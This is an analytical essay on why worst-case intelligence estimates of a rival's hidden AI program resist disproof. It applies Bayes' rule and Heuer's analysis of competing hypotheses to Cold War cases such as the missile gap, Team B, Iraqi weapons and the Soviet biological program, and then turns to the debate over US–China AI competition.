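# Why worst-case estimates of a rival's AI program are hard to disprove

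## What it takes to disprove a worst-case estimate

A worst-case estimate of a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) program assumes the most dangerous level of capability that the evidence permits, while a most-likely estimate assumes the level that the evidence best supports. Suppose the public record suggests that a rival's best model is nine months behind one's own, but does not rule out a better one that the rival has kept to itself. The lag is the number of months between one side reaching a measured level of capability and the other side reaching it. A most-likely estimate would put the lag at nine months, a worst-case estimate could put it at zero, and both could be honest readings of the same record.

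American intelligence produced both kinds of estimate from the start of the Cold War. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's work on Soviet forces, notes that nobody directly asked whether policy should deal with the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. The choice belonged to policymakers, but intelligence officers sometimes made it for them by hedging toward the most plausible worst case. They reasoned that an underestimate could lead to disaster and defeat, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. The errors could be very large. During the "missile gap", a December 1957 estimate allowed for up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the actual number was four. Garthoff adds that the insurance argument left out how American reactions to an inflated threat could change what the Soviet Union chose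 to build.

From 1946 to 1952, American agencies wrote parallel series of estimates, one on a rival's capabilities (what it could do) and one on its intentions (what it meant to do). Garthoff reports that in the capability papers the agencies usually imagined an attack a year and a half to two years ahead, a date that kept moving later, and did not address how likely war was. Claims about hidden AI programs often combine capability and intention. The claim that a rival has secretly trained a stronger model than any it has shown depends both on whether it had the means, such as enough chips, and on whether it decided to train one. A count of chips cannot settle whether it made that decision.

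Most of the public material on worst-case estimates is American and concerns the Soviet Union or, more recently, China, but the reasoning holds for any pair of rivals. An analyst in Beijing who wonders what an American company has not released faces the same problem.

### How developers make a model, and what outsiders see

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside its neural network. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. Using the finished model also requires chips, and more of them if it works through long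 chains of reasoning before answering.

Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published the weights. Other developers sell access and keep the weights private. A developer can also use a model inside its own organisation, before or without any public release. This is called internal deployment. Outsiders know little about how companies build most advanced models and, according to Bengio and colleagues, especially little about internal deployment.

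Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, and it depends on the number and quality of the chips and on how long they run. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Multiplying the two gives effective compute, so a developer with half a rival's compute and algorithms twice as efficient is level with it. Better algorithms are harder for outsiders to detect than chips, because chips have to be manufactured, shipped and powered, while an algorithm may exist only in a file and in the heads of a few engineers. Developers can also gain capability with few resources through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by state-of-the-art models.

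An observable is anything an outsider can measure, such as a chip shipment, a power line or a published model, that bears on a hidden capability. Some observables give a floor, which is the least capability consistent with them. For example, the maker of a strong open-weight model has at least that model. A ceiling, the most capability consistent with an observation, is much harder to establish. Worst-case estimates fall between the floor and the ceiling. The most alarming ones rest on the assumption that a state has a covert project, one whose existence or scale it hides from other states.

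### What a clean search is worth

To disconfirm an estimate is to make it much less probable by evidence, short of strict disproof. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, measures how far a given observation does this. The CIA tried the rule on past crises in 1967, and Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, explained it to intelligence officers in its simplest form: the revised odds are the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. That ratio is how probable an observation is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. For a search that turns up nothing, the rule reads as follows, with the upright bar meaning "given that":

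posterior odds = prior odds × P(no trace | program exists) / P(no trace | no program)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a secret program, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. A search that would find a real program 90% of the time, and never gives a false alarm, then finds nothing. The chance of finding nothing is 0.1 if the program exists and 1 if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 0.025, which is a probability of 0.025 divided by 1.025, or about 2.4%. If the search would find a real program only 30% of the time, the ratio is 0.7 and the probability falls only to about 15%. The table compares this analyst with a more worried colleague who started at 60%.

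| Chance that the search would find a real program | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | What remains of a 20% prior | What remains of a 60% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 2.4% | 13% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 9% | 38% |
| 30% | 0.7 | 15% | 51% |
| 0% | 1 | 20% | 60% |

The two are about eleven points apart after a strong search but still 36 points apart after a weak one, even though neither has made a mistake. Zlotnick ran into the same difficulty when replaying the months before the Cuban missile crisis. The exercise started with odds of ten to one against a Soviet shipment of strategic missiles, and the evidence up to mid-September 1962 lowered them only to three to one against. Intelligence collection had been massive, but it covered comparatively few subjects, and the starting odds can dominate the result when there are few separate pieces of evidence.

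Weak searches can add up if they are independent. Seven clean searches, each with a 30% chance of detecting a program, would reduce the 20% prior to about 2%, slightly lower than the one strong search would. If all seven look for the same type of building from the same satellite, they will all miss a program housed in another type, and the last six add almost nothing.

Evidence also becomes less relevant over time. Zlotnick pointed out in a later article, *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, that an item bearing on a government's policy in January bears less on its policy in February, because governments make new decisions. People also revise their estimates too little, even on evidence they accept. Zlotnick describes experiments at the University of Michigan in which subjects judged, item by item, the evidence in invented international crises. When their own judgments implied odds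 of 19 to 1 in favour of peace, they typically settled on about 6 to 1. Someone can therefore hold on to a worst-case estimate without disputing any of the evidence against it.

### The reply that the rival is hiding it

The holder of an estimate can protect it against clean searches by maintaining that the rival hides perfectly, as in the bottom row of the table. On that assumption, a clean search is exactly as probable with the program as without it, so the ratio is 1 and no number of clean searches changes the odds.

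*Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer 1981) remarks that an analyst can fit almost any evidence to the hypothesis of deception, which is "almost immune to disconfirmation" once assumed. Richards Heuer was a CIA operations officer for 24 years and researched and taught the deception practices of opposing services, according to the CIA's *Remembering Richards J Heuer*. *Of Conspiracy Theories*, by the philosopher Brian Keeley (1999), describes a more extreme version, in which believers in a conspiracy theory count evidence against it as evidence for it. They reason that the more such evidence the authorities produce, the more the authorities must want people to believe the official story. Under Bayes' rule, finding nothing would be evidence of a program only if it were more probable with a program than without one, which means a likelihood ratio above 1. Secrecy can normally do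 no more than make a rival with a program look just like one without. The rare exception is a rival that also removes the false alarms that would be present without a program.

Sometimes, though, the rival really is hiding a program. In November 1990 American agencies had detected no coordinated Iraqi nuclear weapons program and judged that Iraq would probably not have a weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had concealed a broad program and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of the 2005 inquiry into the later intelligence failure over Iraq, accepts that this history made continued suspicion reasonable. Deception has also often worked in war. Heuer cites Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968, in which deception succeeded in 91% of the cases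 where it was attempted.

By 2002, Iraq had been trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most American intelligence agencies judged that they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Their theory "almost could not be disproved", in the words of the WMD Commission, because they counted both confirming and contradictory facts in its favour. Postwar investigators concluded that rockets best explained the tubes and that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons program after 1991.

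The argument is legitimate when the evidence for concealment does not depend on a search finding nothing. A defector's account of camouflage work, or invoices from a front company that buys chips, would be evidence whether or not a search had found anything. The argument is circular when an analyst infers concealment from the missing trace and then uses concealment to explain why the trace is missing. Zlotnick similarly warned that analysts who judge the reliability of an informant's report by their opinion of the hypothesis are in a "circular rut" that mathematics cannot fix.

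An analyst who thinks a program could be perfectly hidden can include that possibility in the calculation, but must do so before the search. Suppose the 20% prior is split evenly between a perfectly hidden program and one with ordinary secrecy, at ten points each. A search with a 90% chance of detecting the ordinary program, if it finds nothing, cuts that program's share from ten points to one and leaves the hidden program's at ten. With 80 points for no program, the probability that a program exists is then 11/91, or about 12%. Further searches of the same kind can lower it to about 11%, but no further. If the analyst had put only a tenth of the prior on perfect hiding, the limit would be about 2.4%.

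The probability that remains after a search finds nothing depends on how plausible perfect hiding was before anyone looked. Evidence on that includes how many people and how much electricity such a project needs, and how well the rival has kept comparable secrets. It would be an arithmetic error to wait until the search finds nothing and then transfer the nine lost percentage points to the hidden version.

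### Competing hypotheses

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), which draws on articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, offers a practical procedure for cases like this. Heuer says most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right and check whether the information supports it. It usually does, because most of the information would support other answers too. A high temperature, for example, shows that a patient is ill but does little to show which illness the patient has.

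The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* has the analyst draw up a matrix, with every reasonable hypothesis across the top and every significant item of evidence down the side, including assumptions and expected evidence that did not appear. The analyst first works across each row, judging how well the item fits each hypothesis, and strikes out items that fit them all. The analyst then works down the columns, trying to reject hypotheses. The hypothesis with the fewest serious inconsistencies ranks highest, even if another has more items in its favour. Finally, the analyst rechecks the few items on which the ranking depends, reports the likelihood of all the hypotheses, and names future observations that would show events taking a different course.

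For a suspected AI program, the columns might be no program beyond the visible one, a hidden program with ordinary secrecy, and a hidden program with near-perfect secrecy. An official denial is consistent with all three, so it doesn't help analysts choose between them. A large purchase of chips with no known user fits either kind of hidden program better than it fits no hidden program. A satellite search that finds nothing is strong evidence against a program with ordinary secrecy but very weak evidence against one with near-perfect secrecy. Anyone who defends the last hypothesis must also list what would count against it, and if the list is empty, they know of no evidence that could disprove their estimate.

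Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* distinguishes unproven hypotheses, which have no evidence for them, from disproved ones, which have positive evidence against them. Deception is usually unproven because competent deceivers leave little evidence, so Heuer wanted analysts to keep the hypothesis until something disproved it or, at least, until a systematic search had found nothing. The second condition sets a point at which analysts should start to become less suspicious. How much less depends on what observable consequences the suspected plan would have and how likely anyone was to observe them, questions Heuer had already posed in 1981. The answers give the numerator of the likelihood ratio.

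General alertness to deception is no substitute for this work. Whaley found ten cases in which detailed plans for an attack reached the enemy beforehand. The enemy believed all five sets of plans that were fabricated and dismissed four of the five genuine sets as fabrications. Heuer argued that wary analysts tend to reject whatever does not fit their existing beliefs, so those who already believe the rival is far ahead will tend to reject reassuring evidence first.

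### Impossible to disprove, or only expensive

An estimate cannot be disproved, even in principle, if its holder fixes the ratio at 1, but continuing to believe it requires distrusting more and more people and institutions. With each clean result, someone who assumes perfect hiding has to suppose that the rival has also fooled the satellite analysts, then the customs officials, then the defectors. Keeley finds the same problem of growing distrust in unwarranted conspiracy theories, which he denies are simply unfalsifiable.

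The difficulty with estimates of AI programs is more often practical. Evidence could disprove them, but the available evidence is weak and somebody has to pay for more. Satellite photographs were the main evidence that ended belief in the missile gap within a single year, 1961. If every available observation has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, it takes 22 independent ones to match a single search that finds nothing but would have found a real program nine times in ten. Gathering them takes time, and the rival keeps training models meanwhile. A search that found nothing in the spring is poor evidence about a training run that began in the summer.

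## Four past estimates and what settled them

Outsiders eventually disproved the missile gap, but missiles were unusually easy to count. The case is still a reassuring precedent in arguments about AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, for instance, cites it against talk of an "AI gap" with China. Three other cases are a harder test of the comparison: a Soviet submarine detector that American analysts feared in the 1970s, Iraq's weapons in 2002, and the Soviet biological weapons program, a real program that outsiders underestimated.

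### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. In December the CIA projected a Soviet force of up to 10 prototype ICBMs at some point between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 missiles about a year later, and 500 missiles two or at most three years after the first ten.

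The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the estimate of 500 Soviet ICBMs to an earlier "bomber gap", in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode. In July 1955 American attachés counted 28 Bison long-range bombers at a Moscow air display, and the Air Force assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many. It also assumed that Moscow would want about 500 bombers, enough to hit its targets in the United States. CIA economists under Edward Proctor then found that the planes' tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, with none in between, so the factory was building in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force supposed. According to Kaplan, the bomber forecast was dropped only after Sputnik, when Air Force intelligence in effect changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the 500. The tail numbers had refuted the bomber estimate,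 but Air Force intelligence still believed that the Soviet Union was building a force to destroy America's, and it now applied that belief to ICBMs, which nobody had counted yet.

The first evidence against the missile forecast was a shortage of tests. By the summer of 1958, American monitoring stations had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests, and none for some time. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told CIA director Allen Dulles that the real number was much higher. An interagency committee looked for the extra tests and found none. Lanphier did have a point, since in Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready. Either the CIA had missed some tests, as he believed, or the forecast was wrong.

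The pause in testing was ambiguous too. Garthoff records that CIA, Army and Navy analysts took it as a sign of technical trouble, while the Air Force thought it meant that the missile worked and was being deployed. Khrushchev encouraged the alarming reading by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and in June CIA analysts accepted this as fact. In August a panel of missile experts, who had expected 30 to 40 tests by then, learned of 25 and concluded that the program was moving at a deliberate pace and was not a crash effort.

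The forecasts came down only slightly. The table compares the national estimate of February 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis established. Both come from a history by two CIA analysts that Bird and Bird include.

| Date | Actual launchers | Most agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
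| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

When the agencies issued these figures, they had not identified any operational launch sites. A working group then reviewed about 95 suspected locations and reported in April 1960 that it could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. It rated four others as possible and none as probable. Defenders of the high estimates answered that the U-2, the American spy plane, had not yet photographed large parts of the country. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, went further and claimed in briefings that missiles were hidden in barns and medieval monasteries.

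Coverage had real gaps, so failing to find a launch site proved little. Proctor and his colleague Roland Inlow found it harder to explain why there was no sign of anything else a deployment would need. They asked American contractors what deploying missiles involved. Inlow worked out that a Soviet force of 500 would have required many factories and up to 500,000 construction workers, a workforce too large to hide even if a monastery might conceal a missile.

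In August 1960, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* gave three estimates of how many missile launchers the Soviet Union would have in mid-1963, which are preserved in the State Department's edition. Dulles favoured 400, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. *Soviet Capabilities* acknowledged that there was too little direct evidence of the program's scale and that it relied partly on what was known of Soviet strategy and production habits. The head of Army intelligence objected in a footnote that much of the direct evidence consisted of negative indications, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to unrealistic overestimates. He was right, but others discounted the Army's figures because it competed with the Air Force for money and stood to gain from a smaller missile threat.

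By then U-2 flights over the Soviet Union had ended, after the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960 as it flew to photograph suspected missile sites. Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellite, replaced them and succeeded in August on the program's fourteenth attempt. That one mission brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights, but it gave no direct evidence about ICBM deployment. The first pictures of an ICBM site came from a mission launched in December. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was passing documents to the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force barely existed.

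Even so, the main estimate of June 1961 still gave 50 to 100 launchers for that summer, and the Air Force insisted on at least 120. Its drafters could not tell whether evidence was scarce because of poor coverage and Soviet secrecy or because the force was small. In September, after seeing more Corona film, they cut the figure to between 10 and 25. According to the State Department's edition of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they had learned that launch sites in the field closely resembled installations at the test range, so they knew what to look for. They found that many suspected areas held no missile complex, and that two confirmed or possible complexes were in places nobody had suspected.

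Bird and Bird write that only full coverage of every potential site could prove the negative. Yet the analysts made this cut with good coverage of only a little more than half of the most likely areas, which was enough because the force they were looking for was so large. The new Soviet complexes held about eight launchers each, so the Air Force's 120 would have filled fifteen of them. If the analysts could see half the ground, and the Soviets had placed their sites without regard to which half, the chance of all fifteen lying in the unseen half would have been about 1 in 33,000. A single site with four launchers would have been missed half the time. Partial coverage could therefore rule out a large force but leave the size of a small one uncertain, so the analysts kept an upper figure of 25 to allow for complexes they might have missed.

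The true number was four, so the revision was still too high. In a memoir quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Daniel Ellsberg remembered the 1961 estimate as exactly four, but the declassified text gives 10 to 25. The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50 for mid-1961 and 250 for mid-1963. The other agencies forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. By that October, according to a later estimate published by the State Department, analysts had identified 18 complexes with about 220 launchers in various stages of construction.

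The photographs also corrected an underestimate. Garthoff notes that estimates in 1960 put the Soviet requirement for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which threatened Europe, at 250 launchers. Analysts had expected mobile units, but Corona found fixed sites in a belt from the Baltic to Ukraine. They raised their forecast in September 1961 and kept raising it as more sites appeared, and the total reached 709.

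This took almost four years, and the last thirteen months came after the first successful Corona flight. In the meantime, the United States began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once.

### Team B and the missing submarine detector, 1976

In 1976 George Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, gave a panel of outsiders the same data the official estimators used and asked for an alternative view of Soviet aims. The panel, known as Team B, worked for at most twelve weeks under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian. In its report, which the CIA printed as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the team acknowledged that its members were chosen because they were known to take a sombre view of the Soviet threat.

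One passage of the report concerns American missile submarines, the part of the nuclear force most likely to survive an attack because they were hard to find. Navies normally search for submarines by sound. Non-acoustic methods rely on other traces, such as a disturbance in the earth's magnetic field or the waves a submerged hull leaves behind. The official estimate for 1975 was that the Soviet Union had little chance of detecting and tracking these submarines in the open ocean within ten years.

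Team B argued that neutralising the submarines was among Moscow's highest priorities and that the Soviets had made a major commitment to non-acoustic research in the mid-1960s. Their spending on anti-submarine research had also risen considerably over ten years. The team wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand", and that this could mean the Soviets had already deployed some non-acoustic systems and would deploy more in the next few years.

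This is more careful than the version critics usually attack. Team B wrote "could be" and described a substantial body of intelligence on Soviet research going back to the mid-1960s, though it had no evidence of a finished product. Garthoff's account suggests that it lacked evidence of the research too.

The inference is still weak. If the physics were difficult, a large research effort could easily fail to produce a working system, and the team's own evidence suggested that the physics was difficult. Its example of a technical breakthrough was an American device that doubled the range of airborne magnetic detection to a mile or more, which is very little in an ocean. Team B gave no reason to think that finding no system was more likely if the Soviets had secretly deployed one than if their research had failed.

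The team had a stronger case when it objected to the official forecast's confidence. American analysts only partially understood the Soviet research, so a flat negative for the next ten years was hard to justify. The team asked for neutral scientists to review evidence that the Navy guarded closely, which was a reasonable way to settle the question. But it also suspected that the official forecast reflected a wish to protect the American submarine program. Such a suspicion gives a reader reason to distrust reassuring analysis whatever the evidence behind it.

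No single observation refuted the idea of a hidden detector. During the Reagan administration, a decade after Team B, some defence advocates were still calling for research to counter non-acoustic detection. Garthoff, writing after the Cold War, concluded that the threat never arose and that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate had proved wrong. Team B's easiest claim to check was its forecast that the Soviet Union would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. It had 235. Garthoff also found no evidence that Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war, but he accepts that intelligence could not resolve that question at the time and that nobody can fully resolve it now.

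Team B's defenders put more weight on its method than on its forecasts. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, complained that scientists had come to dominate American nuclear strategy and that they worked as if anything nobody could observe and measure did not exist. He argued that they had therefore neglected Soviet military writings, which treated nuclear weapons as a means of winning wars. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the team with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat, especially by exposing "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that a rival thinks as one's own side does. The Senate Intelligence Committee faulted the exercise for representing only one segment of opinion and for spending much of its effort on old estimates, though it agreed that the official estimates needed improvement.

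Analysts do make the mirror-imaging error, and Garthoff himself blames it for the low estimates of Soviet medium-range missiles. Pipes was also right that something can exist without being observed, but this shows only that a hidden detector was possible.

### Iraq, 2002 to 2004

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. They estimated the chemical stock at 100 to 500 tonnes. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear program. The agencies also judged that they were seeing only part of Iraq's effort because Baghdad was working so hard to conceal it. Anyone who accepted that judgment could blame concealment if later searches failed to find weapons.

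The WMD Commission, which Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb chaired, later examined how analysts had reached these conclusions. The chemical estimate relied heavily on satellite pictures of a type of tanker truck that analysts associated with moving chemical munitions but that also had other uses. Activity at suspect sites also seemed to increase in 2002 partly because the satellites were photographing those sites more often. For the biological program, the agencies relied on an Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, whose account of mobile laboratories turned out to be invented.

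United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and worked there until March 2003. They found some empty chemical warheads and missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpile and no active program. American officials replied that Iraq was moving things before the inspectors arrived. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, played the Security Council an intercepted conversation in which Iraqi officers talked about having evacuated a site before a visit. Officers might evacuate a site to hide weapons or to clear out old scrap that could cause trouble. Iraq had also failed to account for materials it had possessed before 1991, and Hans Blix, the chief inspector, warned against concluding either that these still existed or that they did not.

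The invasion settled the question because it let the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to find the weapons, enter any site, read captured documents and interview the scientists and officials responsible. Charles Duelfer, who led the group in its final phase, reported in September 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991 and that there were no credible indications of renewed production. The nuclear program had also ended in 1991. Iraq had carried out much of the destruction in secret and without adequate records, so it could not prove it afterwards. The missing paperwork, which had looked like a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, was partly a result of this secrecy.

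Duelfer's findings on intent were less clear-cut. He concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to resume weapons work once sanctions ended and cared about how strong Iraq looked to Iran. But his group found no formal written plan to revive the work. Investigators with full access to the country could show that the stockpile was gone, but they still had to infer what Saddam would have done next.

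### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union's biological weapons program shows that claims of a hidden program are sometimes true. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. It then greatly expanded its program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, put its staff at about 30,000. The armed forces also had their own laboratories.

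Outsiders had one strong clue, an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological facility. The United States accused Moscow of breaking the treaty, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who looked into the outbreak in the 1980s, found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he and his colleagues worked in the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the facility, which pointed to an airborne leak.

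So American officials suspected a violation but had little idea of its extent. A plant that grows bacteria for vaccines uses much the same fermenters as one that grows them for weapons, and a satellite photograph shows only the building. There was also reason to doubt that the program was large. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had little military use, and it was natural to assume that the Soviets had reached the same view. Team B's warning about mirror-imaging would have been useful against that assumption.

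In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a program far larger than Western governments had thought. American and British officials visited four of its sites in January 1991. Their hosts continued to deny that the work was offensive, although the visitors saw equipment that was hard to explain any other way. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, after almost twenty years of deception, and Alibek reached the United States the same year.

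### What could be counted, and which alarms were right

The first Soviet ICBM weighed about 230 tonnes, and rail was the only practical way to move it. It also needed elaborate support facilities because crews could not store its very cold fuel in the missile for long. Its successor was smaller and easier to handle, but it too went into fixed complexes that took more than eighteen months to build. Analysts knew from the test range what a launch site looked like. Counting launchers also gave them a direct measure of the threat, because the number of launchers determined how many missiles the Soviet Union could fire in a first salvo.

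Because construction was slow, the 1961 photographs put a ceiling on the current Soviet force and also limited how large it could be by 1963. The analysts thought the Soviets might be able to add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963, but only after a large building program. The analysts expected to detect that program, which would give them some warning before the force grew.

None of this held for the other three cases. A submarine detector is dangerous only if it works, and a photograph of its housing doesn't show whether it does. An inspector can count fermenters and so estimate the most anthrax a state could produce, without knowing whether it makes anthrax or vaccine. Intent is the hardest to establish. Counting the missiles didn't end the argument about what they were for. From 1960, Air Force intelligence dissented from the view that the Soviets wanted missiles mainly for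 deterrence, and according to Garthoff, versions of that dissent reappeared in most relevant estimates for the next thirty years.

How easily outsiders could count a weapon or program did not determine whether the alarm about it was right. The alarm about Soviet ICBMs was wrong and so, as far as anyone knows, was the one about the submarine detector. Iraq had no stockpile, but the Soviet biological program was larger than most of those who suspected it had imagined. Before the evidence came in, Iraq in 2002 and the Soviet Union in 1985 would have looked much alike to an outsider, since both had dual-use sites, a government that denied everything and a record of deception. A rule of always believing such suspicions, or of always dismissing them, would have been wrong about one of the two countries. The four cases also do not show how often hidden programs turn out to be real, because they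 are famous cases chosen for the instructive ways they went wrong.

Human sources were important in three of the cases, with different results. Penkovskiy was right about the missiles, but it also took photographs to disprove the missile gap. Pasechnik was right about Biopreparat, where he had run an institute, and site visits, a second defector and finally the Russian president confirmed his account. Curveball claimed to have worked in laboratories that did not exist, and American agencies relied on him without being able to question him. In each case it mattered whether other evidence could confirm the source's account. There is often little to check a defector's story against when nobody can count anything.

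The estimates also differed in what it took to settle them. Corona was expensive, but it worked from orbit and did not need Soviet consent. The United States learned what Iraq had by occupying the country, and the full extent of Biopreparat came out only as the Soviet state collapsed.

Parts of an AI program resemble each of these cases. A large data centre is like a missile complex, in that it is fixed, slow to build and visible from above. The capability of the model inside is more like the submarine detector, because a photograph of the building does not show how well the model works. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article points out that software may be harder to verify than traditional military technology. It also cites Missy Cummings, an AI researcher, who argues that a state can fake AI advances fairly easily and lead others to chase capabilities that may be out of reach. Khrushchev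 exaggerated Soviet missile strength in a similar way until satellites could count the missiles.

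## Three views on how much outsiders can know

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and reportedly cost far less to train. Technology shares fell, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). People have since used the episode to support three views of what outsiders can know about a rival's AI program. Some conclude that the rival's best work is probably hidden and that planners should assume so. Others think outsiders can use a count of the rival's chips to estimate the most it could have built, even in secret. Still others doubt that outsiders can see enough to establish either a threat or the absence of one.

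### Assuming that the best work is hidden

Michael Kuiken sits on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created. In May 2025, he told a think-tank audience that Americans should learn from DeepSeek's sudden gains, according to The Washington Times (2025). "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," he said of the Chinese. "We should assume that at all times."

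American defence planners have reasoned this way before. Robert McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as Secretary of Defense, said that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. He said the United States needed enough nuclear weapons to destroy the Soviet Union even after absorbing the heaviest possible Soviet attack.

Rivals in AI have reasons to conceal their work. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the competition between the United States and China, observes that neither the two governments nor their companies have an incentive to disclose their progress or constraints. The true state of the competition therefore tends to stay hidden until some event exposes it. A state that fears sabotage also has reason to look weaker than it is. Rivals can also become less open over time. Chinese companies have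 published the weights of many strong models, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American company that makes the Claude models, reports that they now seem to be keeping their best ones private.

Analysts have also missed real programs, most seriously in Iraq before 1991 and in the Soviet biological program. Analysts outside America have been surprised too. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners, but not the public, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. According to JPMorganChase, some in China called the model a "reverse DeepSeek". An analyst in Beijing who had assumed that the best American model was being withheld from the public would have been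 right.

Taken literally, though, the assumption is true of almost every developer, because companies finish and test a model before releasing it. The size of the hidden model's lead matters more, but Kuiken gives no figure. Anyone who makes the assumption "at all times" also cannot revise it in response to evidence. It is easier to defend as a rule for planning than as a belief about China.

### The unequal costs of error

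Because missing a real threat can cost far more than preparing for a false one, it can be prudent to plan for the worse possibility even when it is unlikely. How unlikely depends on the costs. Let W be what a government wastes by preparing for a hidden program that does not exist. Let L be what it loses, beyond the cost of preparing, by failing to prepare for one that does. If p is the probability that the program exists, preparing is the better bet when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × W, which is the same as:

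p > W / (W + L)

The table applies this to the analyst who first put the chance of a secret program at 20%, then lowered it to 15% after a weak search or 2.4% after a strong one.

| L as a multiple of W | Prepare if p exceeds | After the weak search (15%) | After the strong search (2.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | Do not prepare | Do not prepare |
| 9 | 10% | Prepare | Do not prepare |
| 99 | 1% | Prepare | Prepare |

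In the bottom row, the government should prepare even after the strong search. If a miss would do enough harm, a government can reasonably keep a worst-case policy long after the evidence has turned against the worst-case estimate.

The calculation can justify a plan, but it doesn't affect p. An analyst who believes 2.4% should report 2.4%. Suppose the analyst reports 15% to be on the safe side, and a minister then applies the 10% threshold because a miss would be nine times as bad as a false alarm. They have allowed for the same danger twice, and the government prepares even though the analyst's actual estimate is below the threshold. The intelligence officers who hedged on behalf of policymakers during the Cold War ran this risk.

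*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on a similar warning from outside intelligence work. In 1983 the US National Research Council, writing mainly about hazardous chemicals, called for a clear distinction between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. Deciding what to do involves value judgements about trade-offs, and mixing the two tasks can distort how people see the risk.

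### What an overestimate can cost

Kuiken saw little harm in overestimating a rival's program. In 2024 his commission had recommended a program to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. AGI means AI that performs at least as well as humans across all cognitive domains. Kuiken estimated that the program would cost $10 billion to $30 billion over several years, a small fraction of the $490 billion that JPMorgan estimates American firms spent on AI in 2025. He also dismissed the fear of setting off an arms race, arguing that one was already under way.

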